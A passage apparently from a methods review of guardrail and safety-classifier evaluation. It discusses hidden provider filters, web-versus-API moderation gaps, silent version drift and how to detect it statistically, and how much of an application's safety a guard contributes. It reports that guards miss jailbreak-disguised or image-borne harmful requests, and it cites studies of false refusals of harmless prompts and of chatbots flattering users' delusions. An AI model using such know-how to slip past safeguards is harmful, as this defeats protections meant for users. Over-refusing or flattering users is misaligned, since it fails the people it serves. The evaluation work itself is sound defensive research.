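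Waibl and colleagues treated these stops as flags because they indicate a judgement about the content. With the stops included, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a false-positive rate of 14.4% on harmless prompts disguised as jailbreaks. Excluding them lowered the rate to 3.5%. For the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 25.6% to 14.2%.

An operator who uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a filter and blocks whatever Anthropic's classifier stops would block an estimated 14.4% of harmless disguised prompts. When Claude does return a label for such a prompt, the label is a false alarm 3.5% of the time.

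Neither figure is the rate Claude would have without Anthropic's classifier, because nobody knows how the model would have labelled the stopped prompts. From Waibl and colleagues' counts, it would have flagged between about 3% and 17% of the harmless prompts. The lower figure assumes that Claude would have passed all the stopped prompts, and the higher that it would have flagged them all. These percentages pool the prompts from three datasets, whereas the 14.4% is the average of the three datasets' rates.

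The same counts show how much the results depend on the application's code. The table compares two applications that use Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a jailbreak filter. The percentages are approximate and are again pooled across the datasets.

| How the application treats a stop | Harmful jailbreaks flagged | Harmless disguised prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| As a flag | 80% | 17% |
| As an error, and lets the text through | 58% | 3% |

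Anthropic's classifier therefore supplied more than a quarter of the detections and most of the false alarms. An operator who treated stops as errors would have a much weaker filter than the published result suggests, though it would also raise fewer false alarms.

Across all six jailbreak and prompt-injection datasets, Anthropic's classifier stopped 3,968 prompts sent to Claude Sonnet 4.6, including 266 harmless ones. The researchers inferred these counts from Claude's empty replies because the saved results don't include the stop reason. On plain requests, the classifier stopped about 54 prompts per run, all harmful. Its false alarms in these tests came almost entirely from disguised prompts.

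Other hosts block requests as well. In the jailbreak and injection tests, Google blocked 395 prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and xAI blocked 555 sent to Grok 4.1 Fast. Each company blocked only one harmless prompt. In the test of plain requests, most of Google's blocks concerned harm to minors. Gemini caught 97 of the 100 requests in that category, but about 42 of those detections were blocks by Google. The test can't show whether Gemini would have flagged the blocked requests itself.

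Filters can also differ between models from the same company. In 2025, Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* suggested that developers who often got refusals from Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 could try Sonnet 4, which had "different usage restrictions". Customers can now have Anthropic automatically retry a stopped request on another Claude model. In a test, some of the verdicts credited to one model could then come from another, so an evaluator should switch off automatic retries or record which model answered.

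Anthropic warns that a conversation will keep triggering refusals after a stop unless the developer removes or rephrases the offending turn. Test software should therefore start a new conversation for each prompt. Otherwise, a single stop could make the judge appear to flag every prompt that follows.

### The same model through an API and on the web

A chatbot used in a browser may have a different wrapper from the same model called through an API. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 statements about sensitive subjects to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 by both routes in October 2025. Judges compared the web and API answers to each statement and decided which was more moderated. Moderation could be a refusal, a content warning or an indirect answer.

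The judges were two of the study's authors, who worked together, and two language models. The table shows how many of the 100 pairs each judge found unequal.

| Judge | Gemini: web more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: web more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

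In *Dual Standards*, the figures from GPT-4o's judgments, 18% on the web against 9% and 13% by API, are the shares of pairs in which one answer was more moderated than the other, though the abstract presents them as moderation rates. GPT-4o judged 84% of Gemini's web answers and 75% of its API answers to be moderated. For ChatGPT, the shares were 74% on the web and 69% by API.

GPT-4o's counts are weak evidence of a difference. If the two routes were equally strict, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 9 would occur about 12% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 13 about 47% of the time. Claude's counts are far too lopsided to be due to chance, but the judges agreed poorly about what counts as moderation. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.18 between the researchers and GPT-4o for Gemini, and 0.15 for ChatGPT. Lipphardt and colleagues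 also used a trained classifier that rated each answer separately. It reversed the result for Gemini, marking 89% of API answers as moderated but 78% of web answers.

The design makes it hard to attribute any difference to a filter. The researchers collected one answer per statement from each route, so they couldn't measure how much two API answers to the same statement would differ. They gave the model its instructions in a system prompt on the API but typed them before the statement on the web. They included no harmless statements, which could have shown whether the web versions were more cautious in general. The web versions may well have been stricter on these statements, since all three judges' ratings lean that way, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

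Hidden layers also affected the choice of judges. The researchers had planned to include Gemini, but the API blocked every attempt, with safety as the stated reason.

Two other studies from 2026 found differences between interfaces, but in behaviour other than filtering. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 75 through the API and 5.5 on the web, where 13 of its 15 answers were zero. Gemini 3 Pro differed in the other direction, averaging 15 through the API and about 36 on the web. The interfaces did not disagree in this way on control statements with well-established answers, so the gaps don't reflect a general failure on one interface.

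In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or support for the delusion, through the API as in the chat product. ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the chat product. The results differed even though OpenAI offers the API versions so that developers can evaluate the models used in ChatGPT.

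An intermediary service may cause part of these gaps. Kirgis and colleagues reached the API models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers. Scarso and colleagues stopped using OpenRouter after scores obtained through it differed by up to 10 points from those obtained directly from the providers. Waibl and colleagues used OpenRouter for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, so the service may have affected that result too.

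These studies give evaluators good reason to test the product people use, because an API test can overstate or understate how strict that product is. They don't establish that web products are generally stricter or more lenient than APIs.

### What paired probes can reveal

Evaluators can investigate a hidden step with paired probes, two requests that differ in only one respect. Suppose the service applies a hidden step h to a text x and then a classifier g:

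score(x) = g(h(x))

If h converts two texts to the same form, they must get the same score, provided that the service always gives the same text the same score. Different scores therefore show that h does not convert the two texts to the same form. Equal scores are less conclusive. If a harmless sentence gets the same score in capitals and in lower case, the service may convert everything to lower case, or the classifier may have learned to ignore capitals. If the service returns only severity levels, two different underlying scores may also fall within the same level.

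Evaluators need to repeat tests because some services' results vary from run to run. With gpt-oss-20b, the number of requests without a readable verdict ranged from 260 to 299 across five identical runs at temperature 0. An evaluator who ran two differently worded prompts once each could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the wording. The number of pairs also matters, because even if 50 pairs all give matching results, the true share of pairs that differ could still be as high as about 6%.

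Lakera Guard caught 83.2% of harmful requests translated into rare languages, compared with 89.6% in the content moderation test. It flagged about 20% of the harmless requests in both tests. If the service treated an unfamiliar language as suspicious in itself, it should have flagged many more of the harmless translations, so the results suggest that it takes the content into account. They don't show whether it uses a multilingual classifier or a hidden translation step. The two tests also used somewhat different mixes of requests, which limits the comparison.

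Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 81% of harmless requests written in code, while Claude Haiku 4.5, for which the researchers recorded no classifier stops, flagged none. The difference could come from the models or from the filters around them. Only about 50 of Sonnet's false alarms across all the jailbreak datasets were labels that the model wrote itself, so many of the 81 flags on coded requests must have been stops by Anthropic's classifier. It is still unclear why the classifier stopped them. It may treat coded text as a warning sign in itself, or it may misread the content.

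The same limit applies to Hartmann and colleagues' tests of group terms, because either a word list or a biased classifier could have raised the scores. The cause doesn't matter to a customer who wants to know whether the service treats groups unequally, but a vendor needs to know it to fix the problem.

Evaluators can probe the wrapper more cleanly with documented settings, which let them change part of it while keeping the text the same. On Azure, for instance, an evaluator could submit the same texts once with all four categories and once with only hate speech. If the hate severity changed, the categories would have to interact somewhere in the service. If it stayed the same, the evaluator could treat the hate result as independent of the other categories, at least for similar texts.

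Differences between interfaces are harder to explain because many things can vary at once. Kirgis and colleagues mention moderation filters, system prompts and a router that sends sensitive conversations to another model. The wording of an answer sometimes helps identify the cause. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the ethnonationalist claim in all 15 of Scarso and colleagues' web tests, but gave it a score of 25 every time through the API. On the web, it explained that a score would lend credibility to the claim's contested framing. Such a specific reason suggests that the refusal came from the model rather than from a separate filter returning a standard message.

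The refusals may still have come from a different system prompt, model version or sampling settings in the web product. The researchers set the temperature to 0 only on the API, so repeating the API test at other temperatures would check the sampling explanation. An evaluator could also try system prompts that encourage caution, but if one of them reproduced the refusals, it would show only that a prompt could have caused them. To find the actual cause, the evaluator would need Anthropic's records of the web configuration.

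## How long does a result hold when the vendor can change the service?

A test result describes a service on the day of the test. The vendor can change the service afterwards, and later responses may not show that it has. Some results hold longer than others. In BELLS-O, most detection rates changed by less than two percentage points over six months, but one commercial guardrail's detection rate for harmful answers rose by almost eight points.

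### Four kinds of change

Version drift is a change in a service's behaviour while its name or model identifier stays the same. Some causes of drift are easier for an evaluator to prevent or notice than others.

The vendor may change a model's weights without changing its name, as AWS does when it updates its guardrails. Retraining can change the verdict on any text, including texts unrelated to the fault the vendor wanted to fix.

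The vendor may also keep the weights and change the hardware, the default settings or the filters around the model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) examined the documentation and contracts of six companies that serve language models and found that two acknowledge such changes. OpenAI says it reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can change a model's output. Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 on July 1, 2026 with the same weights but a new safety filter. A new filter can matter as much as a new model to anyone who uses a Claude model as an LLM judge, since Anthropic's filter accounted for many of Claude Sonnet 4.6's jailbreak detections in BELLS-O.

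An alias is a name, such as one ending in "latest", that points to whichever version the vendor chooses. Four of the six companies use aliases, and Mistral warns that changes can reach people who use them without notice. Even a name with a version number can become an alias. Since October 8, 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this in its changelog, but an evaluator who looks only at the answers would not see the announcement.

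Retirement is easier to notice because the model's name stops working, but nobody can repeat the test afterwards. When Waibl and colleagues repeated their content moderation tests, they had to leave out Grok 4.1 Fast because xAI had retired it.

Vendors usually announce model retirements, but not always as early as they promise. OpenAI and Mistral both state six months' notice for generally available models, but Facchini found that each gave three months for a model in the study. Anthropic promises 60 days. Google states no minimum for stable versions, and Together AI, which hosts other companies' open models, gives two to three weeks. None of the contracts guarantees that a model will stay the same. These terms apply to general-purpose models, including those used as hosted LLM judges. A buyer of a dedicated guardrail API would need to check that vendor's terms.

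### What saved weights can fix

If an evaluator downloads an open classifier and keeps the file, the vendor can't retrain or retire that copy, or redirect the evaluator's requests to another model. Serving conditions can still change, so the evaluator should save the prompt template, software versions and settings along with the weights.

Waibl and colleagues ran ten open classifiers five times each on hardware they rented, and detection of harmful requests varied little between runs for nine of them. The 95% interval for this variation, rounded to one decimal, was ±0.0 points for five classifiers, including Qwen3Guard-8B and WildGuard, and ±0.1 or ±0.2 for four others. X-Guard varied the most, by ±0.9 points.

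The same weights can behave less predictably on a third-party host, which controls how the model is served. The host may, for example, round the weights more coarsely to save memory. It also processes many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, the totals can then differ in their last digits, which is enough to flip a verdict when "safe" and "unsafe" are almost tied. The host can change any of these conditions without changing the model's name.

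Together AI's copy of gpt-oss-20b may be an example, since its number of missing verdicts varied between identical runs. But the model also generates written reasoning before its answer, which gives small differences more chances to grow. Waibl and colleagues didn't run any open model both locally and through a host, so they can't say how much of the variation came from the host.

A host can also stop serving an open model. Together AI removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from its pay-per-use service in May 2026. Anyone with the weights can still run it, though a model that large needs expensive hardware.

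### BELLS-O after six months

Waibl and colleagues compared their content moderation results with a single run from about six months earlier. Of the 22 systems tested both times, 17 stayed within two points of their earlier detection rate on requests, and 16 did on answers. The table lists every system whose rate changed by more than two points on either test.

| System | Requests: change in points | Answers: change in points | Likely cause |
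|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkGuard | +9.0 | +9.5 | Harness: rule for reading replies |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.9 | +4.0 | Harness: rule for reading replies |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Safety-Guard | +1.2 | −3.2 | Harness: rule for reading replies |
| ShieldGemma-2B | −6.5 | −8.6 | Harness: temperature set to 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −0.3 | +7.0 | Harness: written refusals no longer count as misses |
| Lakera Guard | −1.2 | +7.8 | Vendor update |
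| GPT-5.2 | −4.3 | +0.2 | Unknown |
| GPT-5-nano | −3.0 | 0.0 | Unknown |

Eleven scores in the table changed by more than two points, and the researchers attribute eight of those changes to their own harness. The largest changes were in ThinkGuard and ShieldGemma-2B, two open classifiers whose weights no vendor could have altered remotely. Someone who saw only the two sets of scores might have reported severe drift in models that hadn't changed.

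Lakera Guard is the clearest case of a vendor change. Between the earlier run and the later ones, the share of harmful answers it caught rose from about 86% to 93.9%, and its false-positive rate on requests rose from 16.0% to 20.3%. Waibl and colleagues think a vendor update is the most likely reason.

Lakera's gain on answers could also come from a change in the test. The earlier test included 100 hate speech items that the researchers later removed, and Lakera might have done badly on those. To explain the whole gain, it would have had to miss about 92 of the 100, which is unlikely because it catches 83% of hateful requests.

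The update probably changed more than the threshold, because a new threshold alone would have moved detection and false positives in the same direction. On requests, Lakera raised about 13 more false alarms but caught about 13 fewer harmful prompts. A change of 13 among 1,100 harmful prompts is small, and the harness settings also differed, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The drop in GPT-5.2's detection rate on requests, from 93.8% to 89.5%, is harder to explain because the researchers called the model by a name that included a date. Against the other systems' current scores, this moves the model from second place to 13th. Ordinary variation can't account for the drop, because the run-to-run interval over five repeated runs was only ±0.6 points.

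GPT-5-nano's score also fell, while the scores of five other LLM judges moved by 0.6 points or less, so a harness change that affected all judges equally is an unlikely cause. OpenAI may have changed how it serves the GPT-5 models, or the researchers may have changed a setting that affected only those models. The researchers could not identify the cause, and they warn that "a pinned model identifier does not pin the serving stack".

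The comparison is fairly reassuring for a buyer about most systems, but it doesn't help predict whether a particular system's results will hold. A buyer could not have told from the earlier results that those for Lakera Guard and GPT-5.2 would change, while those for OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which the researchers called through its "latest" alias, would stay within a point.

### A bias audit repeated after a year

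Facchini followed hosted models for longer, making 248,400 calls over 13 months with byte-identical prompts. The study measured bias in investment decisions and did not test guardrails, but it used the kind of general-purpose models that evaluators use as LLM judges.

Each model read a start-up's pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The first audit, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, Google and Mistral had retired their models, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service the audit used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same dated name, but it behaved differently.

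In 2025, GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than other founders, and in 2026 it gave them about €13,000 more. Facchini repeated the test five weeks later and the gap moved by only about €700, so the change over the year was much larger than the short-term variation. A joint test of nine effects of gender, origin and university also showed a difference between the two years (p = 0.005). The evidence for any single effect is weaker, because none of the nine changes was significant on its own in the strictest analysis, which treats the founders' names as a sample.

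The results can't show what OpenAI changed. Facchini uses "version drift" only for changes in serving and "product drift" for a replaced or retired model, but concedes that a serving change can't be distinguished from a silent replacement by outputs alone. The 2025 software also didn't record the model name returned with each answer.

The results for the other models show why an evaluator has to measure each model's short-term variation separately. Claude Fable 5.1's gap in favour of elite founders nearly doubled in five weeks under identical settings. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap roughly halved, but it had swung by a similar amount within a single run, so Facchini interprets the change as instability rather than drift.

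Results for a retired model also transfer poorly to its successor. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded elite founders seven percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,000 more. An auditor who relied on the old result would have looked for the bias in the amounts and missed most of it. A guardrail could change in the same way, keeping a similar overall detection rate but missing harmful content in different categories.

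The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. All 16 runs favoured elite founders, across five companies and every date. Broad findings about guardrails may also outlast exact rates. Both BELLS studies found that jailbreak detectors react to the form of an attack, though individual scores changed a great deal.

### Perspective API, from retraining to closure

Researchers have known about this problem for years, largely because of Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to score the toxicity of texts. It became the standard tool, and Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw retrained the model without offering fixed versions or a changelog, and announced updates only in an online group that, by its own account, could not cover all of them.

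In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring the unchanged texts of RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset that other researchers had scored with Perspective in 2020. According to Hartmann and colleagues, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. New scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used benchmark.

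A researcher who scored a new language model with the new version of Perspective and compared the results with published scores from the old version could have mistaken a change in Perspective for progress in the model. The new version was not necessarily worse. Many of the 10,000 old labels may have been false alarms, and vendors often retrain classifiers to correct weaknesses and biases.

Some retraining is necessary because slurs and coded language change. A guardrail that never changes gives repeatable test results but falls behind new attacks, so most operators will want updates. These updates are a problem for evaluators because vendors don't announce them.

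There is similar evidence about general-purpose models. Chen and colleagues queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and, according to Facchini's summary, found large differences between the two months in how each model handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated the models. But drift doesn't affect every task. A later study by other researchers found that an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 gave largely consistent answers in tests of 18 biases in managers' decisions.

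Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, and offers no help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the Perspective part of the 2025 hate speech audit or score new texts with Perspective to compare them with old results. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to study the classifier's past behaviour, but only on those texts.

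### How to detect drift

An evaluator can detect drift by sending the same test set to a service on two dates. The set should be private so that vendors can't find it online and train on it. But a hosted service receives every item it is tested on, so the evaluator should split the set at random and hold one half back from the first test. A later version should score about the same on both halves. If it does much better on the half the service has already received, the vendor may have trained on those items.

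The evaluator then needs to know how much the service varies when nothing has changed. Repeating the test several times on the first date gives an estimate, and spreading the calls over a few days also captures variation between busy and quiet periods. If the service returns scores, the evaluator should save them along with the verdicts, because scores can shift long before many verdicts change.

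The next step is to compare the verdicts item by item. Lakera Guard's false-positive rates of 16.0% and 20.3% correspond to 48 and 61 flags on 300 harmless prompts. With two separate samples of prompts, a difference this large would arise by chance about 17% of the time. Here the prompts were the same, so the comparison depends on how many verdicts changed in each direction. This can't be calculated from the totals, so the table shows two invented cases that both fit them.

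| Verdicts on 300 harmless prompts | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged on both dates | 45 | 28 |
| Flagged only on the first date (b) | 3 | 20 |
| Flagged only on the second date (c) | 16 | 33 |
| Flagged on neither date | 236 | 219 |
| McNemar's test | p = 0.004 | p = 0.10 |

McNemar's test ignores the prompts whose verdict stayed the same. If the false-positive rate hasn't changed, each changed verdict is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In case 1, 19 verdicts changed, and only three went from flagged to allowed. The chance of a split at least this uneven in 19 fair tosses is 0.4%. With 25 or more changed verdicts, Waibl and colleagues, who used the test to compare systems with each other, apply an approximation:

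χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

For case 2 this gives 12²/53, or 2.7, with a p-value of 0.10. The evidence that the false-positive rate rose is therefore strong in case 1 and weak in case 2, although the totals are identical.

McNemar's test can miss drift when changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 40 verdicts change, 20 in each direction, the rate stays the same and the test detects no change. The evaluator should therefore also compare the total number of changed verdicts with the number that change between repeated runs on the same date. In case 2, 53 verdicts changed. If repeated runs usually differ on about 50, those changes are no sign of drift. If they usually differ on two, the service has almost certainly changed, even though the evidence for a higher false-positive rate is weak.

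The size of the test set limits how small a change the evaluator can detect. The smallest change that gives a p-value below 0.05 on McNemar's test is six verdicts, all changing in the same direction. That is 6 percentage points on a set of 100 prompts and 0.6 on a set of 1,000.

Finally, the evaluator has to rule out the harness as the cause of a change. The simplest check is to run a saved open classifier through the same code on both dates. Its weights can't change, so if its results do, the cause is the harness or the local serving setup. The check covers only the code used to test both the classifier and the vendor's service. In BELLS-O, for example, a new rule for reading replies raised Gemini's detection rate by about four points, while most open classifiers moved by less than a point.

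Saved raw replies help the evaluator work out why a result changed. The evaluator runs the current code on the service's old replies, and if the verdicts are the same as before, the reading rule did not cause the change. A log of every request shows whether the prompt or temperature changed. If the requests, the reading rule and the open classifier's results are all unchanged, the evaluator can attribute the difference to the vendor or the host, but can't identify the specific cause, such as new weights or a new filter.

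Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes instead of at fixed intervals. That works for changes that vendors announce, such as a retirement or a redirected name. For silent changes, an operator can run a small test every week and repeat the full evaluation if the test finds a difference. A cut-off of p = 0.05 would produce two or three false alarms a year, so a stricter one, such as 0.001, is more practical.

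## How much of an application's safety comes from its guardrail?

A test of a whole application counts both the main model's refusals and the guardrail's blocks, so an evaluator who credits the guardrail with all of them can badly overrate it.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, sent 100 harmful requests, each in an image, to InternVL3-8B, a small open model that accepts both images and text. (This is a different team from *SafePyramid*'s.) With one guard in front of the model, the application refused all 100 requests, and the guard blocked 99 of them. With another, the application refused 91, but the guard blocked none. The second guard reads only text, so it never received the requests, and the model made all 91 refusals itself. The application's refusal rates alone would make the two guards look almost equally good.

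### Counting blocks and refusals separately

The guards in this study check a request before the model does. When one blocks a request, the application returns a fixed message and the model never sees the text. No request can therefore produce both a guard block and a model refusal, and an evaluator can count the two separately:

guard's share = guard blocks / (guard blocks + model refusals)

In one test, Zhang and colleagues put WildGuard in front of InternVL3-8B and sent 100 disguised harmful requests. WildGuard blocked 28, and the model refused 34 of the 72 that got through. WildGuard therefore accounted for 28 of the 62 requests stopped, or 45%. With a second kind of disguise and a second model, Pixtral-12B, its share stayed below half, between 41% and 45%.

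The researchers counted a reply as a block only if it was identical to the fixed message, because a looser search for similar wording would have counted some of the model's refusals as blocks. They used GPT-5-mini to recognise the model's refusals, and judging the same replies again changed the count by no more than one. Evaluators can apply this method to old experiments if they saved the replies. The researchers thought of the analysis after collecting their first data, so they registered their predictions and tested them on 20 new combinations of conditions, where the predictions held.

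The formula works only for guards that block requests. Defences that rewrite the request or the answer leave no blocks to count. The method needs a small change for guards that check answers, because they act after the model has replied. They can block a reply that is already a refusal, so the evaluator should save the original reply and count these cases separately.

On hosted models, blocks by the provider also add to the refusal count. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's filter returned empty replies to 82–93% of one set of disguised prompts, and Zhang and colleagues counted these as refusals.

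Outsiders can't count a guardrail's blocks exactly, because they don't know which message it returns. They can estimate the split between guardrail blocks and the model's own refusals from error codes, response times and wording. According to Zhang and colleagues, Hackett and Garraghan did this with an average F1 of 0.98, but they first had to probe each system to learn how it usually responds.

### What the guard gets to read

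The guard's share of the application's safety depends heavily on which text the guard receives. The three settings below used the same guard (WildGuard), the same two models, the same set of harmful requests and the same judge. Each test used 100 requests.

| What WildGuard received | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
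| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, before the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can bring about either of the first two settings. WildGuard's 0% came from not receiving the images, not from poor judgement. It blocked none of the 100 harmful requests sent as images and none of 200 harmless ones. In another test, it blocked all 100 requests when they arrived as plain text.

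The 99% setting can't occur in a deployed application. An attacker sends only the disguised version of a request, and if the guard could recover the plain version from it, the disguise would already have failed. Only an evaluator, who has both versions, can give the guard the original. The result shows that WildGuard recognises these requests in plain language, but it doesn't show whether WildGuard recognises them when they are disguised.

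This choice changes the safety results as well as the share. About 1% of requests led to harmful answers when WildGuard read the original requests, compared with 25–48% when it read the disguised versions the attacker sent. A reader who saw only the first figure would wrongly conclude that WildGuard stops nearly all disguised attacks.

Evaluators can make this mistake without noticing. Zhang and colleagues checked the released code of four other test systems and a widely used benchmark. The benchmark stores the original request next to the text that the attacker sends, without marking which is which, so a programmer could easily pass the wrong one to the guard. They found no published results inflated by this error. The inflated figures come from their own experiments, and it isn't known how common the error is elsewhere.

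Access to the original requests, before they were disguised, can also affect defences that don't block requests. ECSO has a model check whether its own answer is harmful and, if so, write a new one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ECSO appeared to reduce harmful answers to one kind of disguised request by 63 percentage points when it had access to the original requests. When it had only what the attacker sent, the reduction was 3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

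The researchers then gave the original request to one step of ECSO at a time, using InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Giving it to the step that judges harm made no detectable difference, so ECSO had not become better at detecting attacks. Giving it to the final step, which writes the new answer, reproduced at least half of the improvement in the two cases where the improvement was large. In that step, the model was answering the original request instead of the disguised one, and it was more likely to refuse.

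### Why the share is not the benefit

The guard's share describes who produced the refusals, but an operator usually wants to know how many harmful answers the guard prevents. This requires an undefended baseline, which is the result of the same test on the same model without the guardrail:

benefit = harmful answers without the guard − harmful answers with the guard

The table compares the share with the benefit in six of the tests by Zhang and colleagues. All requests in these tests were text.

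| Model | Guard | Requests | Guard's share of refusals | Harmful answers without guard | Harmful answers with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | WildGuard | Plain | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| Pixtral-12B | WildGuard | Plain | 100% | 45% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B | Llama Guard 3 | Plain | 84% | 5% | 5% |
| Pixtral-12B | Llama Guard 3 | Plain | 89% | 45% | 9% |
| InternVL3-8B | WildGuard | Disguised | 45% | 57% | 48% |
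| Pixtral-12B | WildGuard | Disguised | 41% | 51% | 31% |

WildGuard produced all of the refusals on plain requests with both models, but it prevented 45 harmful answers on Pixtral-12B and only five on InternVL3-8B. Without a guard, InternVL3-8B refused 96 of the 100 requests and Pixtral-12B refused 14. Most of WildGuard's blocks on InternVL3-8B therefore replaced refusals the model would have given anyway. Llama Guard 3 produced 84% of the refusals on InternVL3-8B but did not reduce the number of harmful answers.

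The case with a 45% share shows the same difference on disguised requests. WildGuard blocked 28 of the 100 requests, and the number of harmful answers fell from 57 to 48. If the model treated the other 72 requests as it would have without a guard, about 19 of the 28 blocked requests would not have led to harmful answers anyway. This estimate is rough because a drop of nine could be due to chance, and harmful answers fell by 16 when the researchers repeated the experiment.

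The baseline matters even more when some guards can't read the input. Without a guard, Pixtral-12B gave harmful answers to 60% of the requests that arrived as images. GuardReasoner-VL, which can read images, reduced this to 2%. With the text-only guards, the rate was 59% for WildGuard and 61% for Llama Guard 3. For InternVL3-8B, the rate was 8% without a guard, 0% with GuardReasoner-VL, 7% with WildGuard, and 9% with Llama Guard 3. An evaluator who tested only InternVL3-8B might conclude that a guard's ability to read images hardly matters.

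Counts of harmful answers also seem to be a steadier basis for comparison than counts of refusals. InternVL3-8B refused 75 of the image requests in the undefended test but 91 behind WildGuard. WildGuard passed all 100 to the model unchanged, so it can't have caused the increase. Harmful answers barely changed, from 8 to 7.

Some studies measure a third outcome, whether the user receives any answer. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) puts an input filter called Jev in front of a model and mainly counts how many harmful-labelled prompts still get a response. But a model can respond to such a prompt with harmless advice, and blocking that response would still count as a success for the filter. The reduction in answers can therefore be larger than the reduction in harmful answers.

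The evaluator also has to repeat the comparison on harmless requests. GuardReasoner-VL blocked 11 of 100 ordinary harmless requests in images, and 81 of 100 harmless ones that researchers had selected because they look harmful. Harmless requests need an undefended baseline too, because models refuse some of them on their own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 3 of 100 harmless text requests with no added defence, but 63 when the researchers attached an unrelated image. An evaluator who tested a guard only on requests with images could attribute most of those refusals to the guard.

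### When the guard and the model fail on the same requests

A guard's detection rate on its own doesn't determine how much it will add to an application. A harmful answer reaches the user only if the guard misses the request and the model answers it, so it matters whether they fail on the same requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for two safeguards that receive the same input. It also works for an input guard and the model behind it:

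harmful answers = g × m + ρ × √( g(1 − g) × m(1 − m) )

Here g is the share of harmful requests that the guard misses, m is the share that the model would answer harmfully without the guard, and ρ is the correlation between these two failures. If the failures are independent, ρ is zero and the combined failure rate is g × m.

Suppose a guard would miss 20% of all harmful requests and the model alone would answer 30% of them. If these failures are independent, 6% of harmful requests get harmful answers. If their correlation is 0.5, about 15% do. The share is 20% if the model answers every request the guard misses, and zero if it refuses all of them. A guard with an 80% detection rate could therefore prevent anywhere from a third to all of the harmful answers the model would otherwise give.

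The results for disguised requests in *0%, 45%, or 99%* are fairly close to what independent failures would produce. Multiplying the failure rates predicts harmful-answer rates of 41%, 27%, 43% and 36% for the four combinations of model and disguise, and the measured rates were 48%, 25%, 44% and 31%.

On 100 plain requests, Llama Guard 3 missed 19, and InternVL3-8B alone gave five harmful answers. If their failures were independent, about one harmful answer would have got past the guard, but all five did. With Pixtral-12B, the same guard let through nine, almost exactly the number expected if failures were independent. InternVL3-8B probably refuses everything that is easy to recognise as harmful, so it fails only on difficult requests, which the guard also tends to miss. Five answers are too few to be sure, but this possibility is a good reason for an operator with a well-trained model to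 test the guard on requests that the model fails to refuse.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether seven safeguards, including a guard classifier and filters that read the model's internal signals, fail on the same harmful goals. They used two older models, mainly Vicuna-7B, and let an automated attack adapt to each safeguard in turn. As a baseline, they ran the attack twice against the model with no safeguard, and the two runs succeeded on much the same goals, with a correlation of 0.62. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation, by at most 0.026, and the experiment was too imprecise to detect such a small difference.

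Much of the apparent overlap between safeguards may therefore arise because some goals are easier to achieve whichever safeguard is in place. Adjusting for this difficulty removed 71% of the association between safeguards other than the guard classifier. If two safeguards fail on the same goals, that alone does not show that they work in similar ways.

These correlations can't be used in the formula above, because the attack used different prompts against each safeguard. They describe whether an attacker can achieve the same goal against both safeguards, not whether a single prompt gets past both. Results for single safeguards also predicted the whole stack's performance poorly. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined the separate results and expected the stack to refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. Their estimate of successful attacks was also too low wherever they had enough data to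 check it.

How much a guard helps also depends on the attack. The guard classifier reduced the first attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference. A second attack, with a thirtieth of the first's search budget, still succeeded 19% of the time against the guard classifier.

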